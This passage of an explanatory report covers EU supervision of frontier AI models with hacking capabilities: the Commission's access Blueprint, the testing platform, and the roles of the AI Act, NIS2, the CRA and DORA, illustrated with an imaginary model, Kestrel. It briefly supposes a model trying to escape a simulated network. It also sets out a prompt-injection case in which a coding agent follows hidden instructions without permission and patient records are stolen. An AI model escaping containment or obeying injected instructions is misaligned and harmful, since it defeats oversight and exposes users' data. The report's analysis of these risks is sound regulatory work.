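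Bertuzzi reported that critics saw it as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork, and that beyond recommendations it was an attempt to negotiate with American companies. This is a fair description of the part about access. But a law obliging companies to supply their models would have taken years to pass, and the US government could still have stopped an American company from obeying it.

#### The Blueprint for structured access

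The most important measure for defenders is the Blueprint, a guidance document on how providers can open restricted models to European organisations. The European Commission wants it to cover EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. It is to contain:

- criteria for choosing among these organisations, and a way to identify those that qualify
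- security requirements, so that access doesn't create undue risk
- a mechanism to speed up access, through which providers would also tell the EU early about programmes they are planning
- a way for organisations that have access to share what they learn
- measures for when a provider or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access

Early notice could be especially useful. The EU started asking for Mythos in April, after Anthropic had chosen its first partners. If the Commission had known about Project Glasswing in February, it could have proposed ENISA as one of those partners and started work on a secure framework before the launch.

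Suppose Kestrel's developer has room for 20 European partners, but 300 organisations apply. The Blueprint might recommend prioritising those that protect the most people and can keep their accounts secure. These criteria would favour a national cybersecurity agency over a university group whose 40 students share one password. This guidance would save the developer a lot of work, because it may know little about Portuguese grid operators or Estonian hospitals.

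But the developer could give all 20 places to banks that already buy its other products. The Blueprint is guidance and creates no new obligations, so the Commission couldn't punish the developer for ignoring it. It also wouldn't give the rejected organisations a right of appeal.

The Blueprint may still have some indirect influence. The Commission says it will identify safety measures that can complement the ones providers already take under the Code of Practice. A provider that follows the Blueprint could cite this in its Model Report as evidence that its partners are trustworthy. The AI Office would probably find it harder to object to access that follows the Commission's own guidance, which gives providers a reason to use the Blueprint.

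#### When access disappears

The measures for withdrawn access are meant for a repeat of the events of 12 June. Suppose a Portuguese grid operator is using Kestrel to check 2,000 programs, and the US government cuts off its access after it has checked 800. The operator would need to keep those results and continue with another model. The Blueprint could help it prepare by recommending that users save their findings outside the provider's systems and test a substitute in advance.

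An openly available model is the safest substitute, because nobody else can switch off a copy that runs on the operator's own computers. It will usually be weaker than the restricted one, but the Commission urges organisations to use such models for defence now instead of waiting for the most advanced ones. The Commission also wants to let organisations test and run models for cyber defence using the computing capacity of the EU's AI Factories, which are publicly supported centres for developing AI.

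No contingency plan can bring the restricted model back. It can only reduce the damage until the provider or its government changes its mind.

#### Buying access together

The Commission also plans to explore joint procurement, in which several member states would buy access to a model as a group. This would apply only where they need timely access for general use.

Buying together would help small countries most. Malta has little bargaining power alone, but 27 countries with about 450 million inhabitants are an attractive customer. They could insist on terms that a single hospital would never get, such as notice before a shutdown or a limit on how long the provider keeps their data. However, this only works if the provider is willing to sell. In the spring Anthropic was holding Mythos back because it thought wider release was unsafe, and a larger order wouldn't have changed that.

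#### The testing platform

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, are to set up the testing platform. It is meant to show whether a model works well in practice at tasks such as scanning for flaws, repairing them and responding to attacks. It will include "cyber ranges", simulated copies of real networks that testers can attack without harming anybody.

The Portuguese operator, for example, might want to know whether Kestrel can repair the software that controls its substations without interrupting the power supply. It could first let Kestrel attempt the repair on a copy of the network. If the repair shut down three simulated substations, the operator would know not to attempt it on the real network.

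Users must arrange their own access to a model, pay their own costs and take responsibility for their test methods. ENISA is to control access to the platform and combine the results, which could help other operators avoid repeating the same mistakes. To save time, the Commission wants to adapt existing cyber ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. It has also invited companies to contribute their own ranges in return for summaries of the results.

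The platform won't test whether providers comply with the AI Act. The Commission explains that judging whether a model suits a particular security task takes different skills from judging the risks it poses and how well its provider controls them. A model could pass one test and fail the other. For example, Kestrel might be excellent at repairing substations but also help criminals attack them.

The separation may reassure providers that a defensive test won't turn into an investigation. But the Commission's plan doesn't cover what should happen if users notice that a model is dangerous, for instance because it tries to leave the simulated network. It would be strange for ENISA to keep such a finding from the AI Office.

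#### Repairing flaws fast enough

Access to a model is of limited use to an organisation that can't fix the flaws it finds. If Kestrel finds 500 flaws in a hospital's systems and the staff can fix ten a week, the repairs will take almost a year. Attackers with a similar model may find the same flaws in days. Anthropic and the Commission both see repairs as the bottleneck.

AI can speed up this work too. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that average repair times fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI-driven scanning spread. With the same reduction, the hospital would still need about six months.

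Much of the plan is therefore about ordinary maintenance. ENISA is to publish advice on AI-powered attacks, modernise the EU's database of software flaws and run a pilot campaign for open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. About 98% of codebases contain open-source software, according to an industry report that the Commission cites. Volunteers often maintain this software in their spare time. The campaign will match important projects with sponsors who can lend them skilled people, AI models or tools. The Commission also plans a competition to develop an AI system that helps security teams throughout the repair process.

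These measures may protect more people than getting Mythos would, and they do not require permission from an American company or the US government.

### Dependence on American companies

The Commission concedes in the plan that the most advanced cyber capabilities come mainly from outside the EU. The Record reports that no frontier AI laboratory has its headquarters in the EU.

The EU depends on foreign companies for cloud computing as well as for models. European companies' share of the EU cloud market has fallen from about 29% in 2017 to about 15%, while three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70%. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued in the debate on the plan that the EU's dependency was mainly about infrastructure. If a French company trained a model as good as Mythos but ran it in an American company's data centres, the US government might still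 be able to interrupt the service.

Some European organisations are already looking for alternatives. heise online reports that the bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with the French developer Mistral AI to prepare for powerful hacking models. The Commission has awarded European supercomputer time to a consortium building an open model, and is working with France and Germany on a joint research effort.

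The Commission estimates that developing Europe's own frontier AI would take hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. The Record contrasts this with two much smaller sums in the plan: €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity, and €100 million for defence technology companies, including ones working on cyber and AI. Together they come to about $342 million, roughly what Meta alone expected to spend per day on capital investment in 2026 (around $125 billion for the year).

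The comparison is a little unfair, because the EU's sums are for specific programmes and Meta's spending covers far more than cybersecurity. But it suggests that Europe will depend on foreign models for years, even if its own projects succeed. In the meantime, its defenders need reliable agreements with American companies.

### Still waiting for the Blueprint

There was no public sign of the Blueprint or the testing platform by early December, less than four weeks before the Commission's deadline for both. For now, a European hospital that wants to use a restricted model has to apply to the provider, which sets its own criteria.

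## What belongs to member states and other EU bodies

The Commission's exclusive power under Article 88 covers only the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. National governments and other EU bodies are responsible for most of what surrounds a model, including many of the products that companies build on it and nearly all the networks that attackers could use it against. European hospitals, for example, answer to their national authorities for their cybersecurity rather than to the Commission.

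If the Portuguese regulator is investigating a product and suspects that the underlying model is at fault, it can only ask the Commission to act, and only when its own work requires it. According to a recital in Springlex's copy of the Act, this arrangement makes the best use of centralised EU expertise.

### National security

Under the Treaty on European Union, national security is the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, does not affect that responsibility and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to a private contractor's system as well as an army's.

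If a French intelligence service used Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier sections, to break into a foreign ministry, the Commission couldn't examine or forbid the operation. But Kestrel's developer also sells the model to banks and hospitals, so it must still test Kestrel, manage the risks and protect the weights.

A model made only for the military is a harder case because the exclusion mentions AI systems but not models. Read literally, the Act could still require a company that sells such a model to a European army to assess the model's systemic risks. The army's government would object that the results reveal what its forces can do, and that the Act must not affect its national security powers "in any event". If a defence ministry built a model and used it only internally, the model would probably never reach the market, so the question wouldn't arise.

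The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on this, but *Privacy International* (2020) gives the Commission an argument. The Court held that EU privacy rules applied to a British law that made telecoms companies pass data to intelligence agencies, because the law imposed duties on the companies. By analogy, the Commission could insist that a private developer secure its model weights, whoever its customers are. It would find it much harder to demand the results of a military hacking test.

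The Commission can demand information and access only from providers. If Kestrel escaped from a defence ministry's network, the Commission could question the developer but not the ministry. The EU treaties also let a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

### Products built on a model

Article 75 of the AI Act determines who supervises an AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been the only supervisor when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes exceptions, mainly where a specialised national regulator already exists.

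For products built on Kestrel, the division looks like this:

| Product or use | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A coding agent from Kestrel's own developer | AI Office |
| A coding agent from an independent start-up in Lisbon | Portuguese authority |
| The developer's own system for a medical device | National authority |
| The developer's own safety system for a power grid | National authority |
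| An assistant inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| A hospital's use of any of these | Authority in the hospital's country |
| An EU institution's use of any of these | European Data Protection Supervisor |

National authorities also continue to supervise certain systems that banks, police forces and border agencies provide, as well as systems for the administration of justice. The Commission supervises Kestrel itself, regardless of who supervises the product.

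The AI Office has stronger powers over these systems than over models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company resists. It can also impose daily penalties until the company complies. Under the rules for these systems, a company may decline a simple request for information but not a binding decision, a distinction that Article 91 does not make.

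So officials could search the developer's Dublin office over its coding agent but not over the model inside it. If they found an unencrypted copy of Kestrel's weights during the search, they could probably use it in a case about the model, because the rules allow them to use what they collect for the purposes of the whole AI Act. But they would need a genuine reason to inspect the agent. The Act's cybersecurity requirements for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, from December 2027 at the earliest, and an ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk.

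A national authority that suspects a breach by a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. Before the Office restricts a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority.

### Three cybersecurity laws

NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and DORA protect organisations and products from attack. None of them limits how good a model may be at hacking, but each can affect an AI provider's security:

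| Law | What it covers | Main supervisors | Does it cover a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Organisations in 18 critical sectors | National cybersecurity authorities | No, but it can cover the company that runs one |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Connected hardware and software | National product regulators | Usually only as part of a product |
| DORA | Financial firms and their technology suppliers | Financial supervisors | No, but it can cover the supplier |

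#### NIS2

The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in sectors such as health, energy and digital infrastructure to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. It applies to cloud services offered in the EU by medium-sized and larger companies, according to a recital in the Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024). A company that sells Kestrel through an API probably offers such a service.

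A cloud company normally answers to the authority of the member state where it has its main EU establishment. That authority can inspect the company, order security audits and give binding instructions. For the largest companies in the most critical sectors, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

National authorities may therefore be able to order measures that the Commission can't clearly order under the AI Act, such as encrypting a backup of Kestrel's weights. An Irish authority applying NIS2 could order this if the backup is on a network that the developer's Irish company uses for its services. Article 88 wouldn't prevent it, because the authority would be enforcing NIS2 rather than the AI Act. But if only the American parent company uses the backup server, the authority would have a much weaker case.

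NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but in its July 2026 Action Plan the European Commission was still urging governments to do so "as a matter of urgency".

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to products "with digital elements" that connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design these products securely and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Products must not have any known exploitable vulnerabilities, and manufacturers must fix new ones without delay, as Skadden's *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026) summarises. The Commission's July 2026 guidance allows a short delay where the risks justify it. Cost alone does not justify a delay, according to Freshfields'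 *Product Risks Today* (2026).

Software counts as a product only if a user downloads, installs or otherwise receives it, so the CRA generally doesn't cover software that people only use remotely (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The Kestrel model is therefore outside the CRA if customers reach it only through an API. If the developer sells a package that customers install on their own servers, the package is probably covered. Whether weights alone are covered is less certain, because the CRA defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. Publishing them free of charge usually wouldn't trigger a manufacturer's duties anyway, unless the company makes money from them in some other way.

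A coding agent that programmers install on their computers is a product under the CRA, even if the model runs in a data centre. If the same company built both, the remote service that runs the model can count as part of the product, because the agent can't work without it. But according to a recital, the CRA doesn't require measures to secure the manufacturer's network as a whole. A regulator could ask whether the agent's connection to Kestrel is secure, but would struggle to use the CRA to demand background checks for everyone with access to the model's weights.

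If the start-up in Lisbon builds its agent on Kestrel, the start-up is responsible for the product. Kestrel's API isn't legally part of that product, because the start-up didn't develop it. The start-up can ask Kestrel's developer for help with a flaw, but the CRA doesn't make the developer the agent's manufacturer.

Since 11 September 2026 the CRA has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, including for products already on the market. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available for an exploited flaw, or a month after the 72-hour report for a severe incident. Apart from reporting and some rules on certification bodies, the CRA applies only from December 2027, which seems to mean that regulators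 can't use its fines against late reporters until then.

#### DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. National financial supervisors enforce it, together with the European Central Bank (ECB) for the eurozone's largest banks. A bank that uses Kestrel for a critical function must secure a contractual right to inspect and audit the developer, which can refuse but would then lose the bank as a customer.

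Supervisors can also put pressure on banks over AI without any power over the model. On 7 July 2026 the ECB told eurozone banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-powered cyber threats, according to Ethiack's *ECB Cyber Resilience AI Deadline*.

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory agencies designate suppliers as critical to the financial system. The agencies can then demand information from these suppliers, inspect their premises and make recommendations. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Financial inspectors may therefore get inside a cloud company's data centre when the AI Office can't, but only to check risks to banks, not whether a model's provider complies with the AI Act.

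### Why ENISA can test but not give orders

Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, ENISA advises, shares knowledge, supports member states and helps develop certification schemes (ENISA, 2026). A provider can let ENISA test a model, as it could with any other partner. But ENISA can't order the provider to change the model, because the Cybersecurity Act doesn't give it that power and Article 88 of the AI Act reserves it for the Commission.

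Certification doesn't give ENISA this power either. ENISA can prepare a certification scheme, for cloud services for example, but the Commission adopts it and companies normally choose whether to apply. If ENISA's testers found that Kestrel's filters were useless, they could tell the developer and, if the access agreement allowed it, the AI Office. Only the AI Office could then enforce the AI Act against the developer.

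The CRA gave ENISA the new job of running the platform through which manufacturers send their reports. ENISA receives most reports at the same time as the national cybersecurity team and publishes details of fixed flaws in an EU database, but it can't punish a manufacturer for reporting late.

The Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026, according to Passwork's *Spring 2026 EU cybersecurity update* (2026). Freshfields reports that the revision would strengthen ENISA's role in handling software flaws and in day-to-day cooperation between countries. It would also create a framework for non-technical risks from technology suppliers, such as pressure from a foreign government. That framework could eventually affect which suppliers a European power company may use. The revision wouldn't make ENISA a supervisor of AI models.

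### A flaw in a coding agent

Suppose Kestrel's developer sells a coding agent that programmers install on their computers. A hospital in Liège uses it to maintain its appointment system. An attacker hides instructions in a piece of free software, and the agent reads them during a routine update. Because of a flaw, it carries them out without asking the programmer for permission. The attacker copies 40,000 patient records and halts appointments for two days.

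The hospital discovers the attack and the missing records at 9 a.m. on Monday 17 January 2028. At noon on Tuesday the developer confirms that an attacker has exploited its agent. These are the main reports:

| From | To | Law | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Belgium's cybersecurity centre | NIS2 | Early warning by Tuesday 9 a.m., fuller report by Thursday 9 a.m. |
| Hospital | Belgian data protection authority | GDPR, the EU's privacy law | Thursday 9 a.m. |
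| Developer | Ireland's cybersecurity centre and ENISA | CRA | Early warning by Wednesday noon, fuller report by Friday noon |
| Developer | AI Office | AI Act and Code of Practice | Sunday 23 January |

The developer reports to Ireland even though the victim is Belgian. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a manufacturer reports to the cybersecurity team of the country where it mainly takes decisions about its products' security. This developer takes those decisions in California, so it reports to the team in Ireland, where it has the most EU employees. It files the report on ENISA's platform, and the Irish team passes it on to its counterparts in Belgium and other countries where the agent is available. In exceptional cases the Irish team can delay this, for example if sharing the details would help attackers before a fix exists.

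The last report in the table is the least certain. If Kestrel followed hidden instructions, the model contributed to the breach, and the stolen patient records help show that the incident was serious. If the flaw was in the agent's ordinary software, the developer could argue that the model wasn't at fault. ENISA doesn't list the AI Office among the recipients of reports from its platform, so the Office might not hear about the flaw unless the developer or another authority tells it.

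The authorities also have different powers afterwards, and none can settle the whole case alone. The Belgian authorities can order the hospital to improve its defences. A national product regulator can require the developer to repair the agent or take it off the market. The AI Office can investigate the model if Kestrel's safeguards were inadequate. ENISA can help warn other hospitals.

Small changes to the facts would change where the reports go. The start-up in Lisbon would have reported the flaw to the Portuguese cybersecurity team if it had made the agent. If programmers had used the agent only in a browser, it probably wouldn't be a CRA product, and the developer's duty to report would depend mainly on NIS2 and the AI Act. If the victim had been a bank, it would have reported the attack to its financial supervisor under DORA instead of reporting under NIS2.

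A hospital may have to file several incident reports while it is still dealing with a cyberattack. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point at ENISA for reports under EU laws including NIS2, DORA and the GDPR. This would reduce the paperwork without changing which authority is responsible.

### One supervisor or 27?

The best argument for a central supervisor is that a model is the same in every member state, while people who can test it are scarce. If the AI Office's safety unit were split among 27 countries, each would get one or two people, too few to evaluate even one advanced model properly. Providers would also have to answer the same questions 27 times, or would deal mainly with one country and perhaps choose a lenient one. A large company would find it harder to ignore a regulator for the whole EU market than the regulator of a small country.

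National control has advantages where local knowledge matters. The Belgian authorities know which hospitals share software and can send someone to Liège the same day. Some national cybersecurity agencies also have far more experience of real attacks than the AI Office. Their governments may be unwilling to share secret information about foreign hackers with the Commission, even if it would help officials there judge which attackers a provider should prepare for.

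Centralisation also lets one failure affect everyone. Passwork reports that hackers stole more than 350 gigabytes of data from the Commission's cloud accounts in March 2026. If a similar attack reached the AI Office's files, the hackers could learn how several leading companies protect their model weights. And if the Commission avoids a case because it fears American tariffs, no national authority can use the AI Act's powers over models in its place.

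The present division of responsibilities makes sense overall, because few people have the skills to test models, while protecting a hospital requires people nearby. Its weakest point is that the Commission may not respond when a national authority sees a danger in a model. The authority is entitled to an answer within four months for systems under the AI Office's supervision, but Article 88 sets no deadline for models. Adding one would make it harder for the Commission to ignore a national authority's warning, while keeping a single supervisor.
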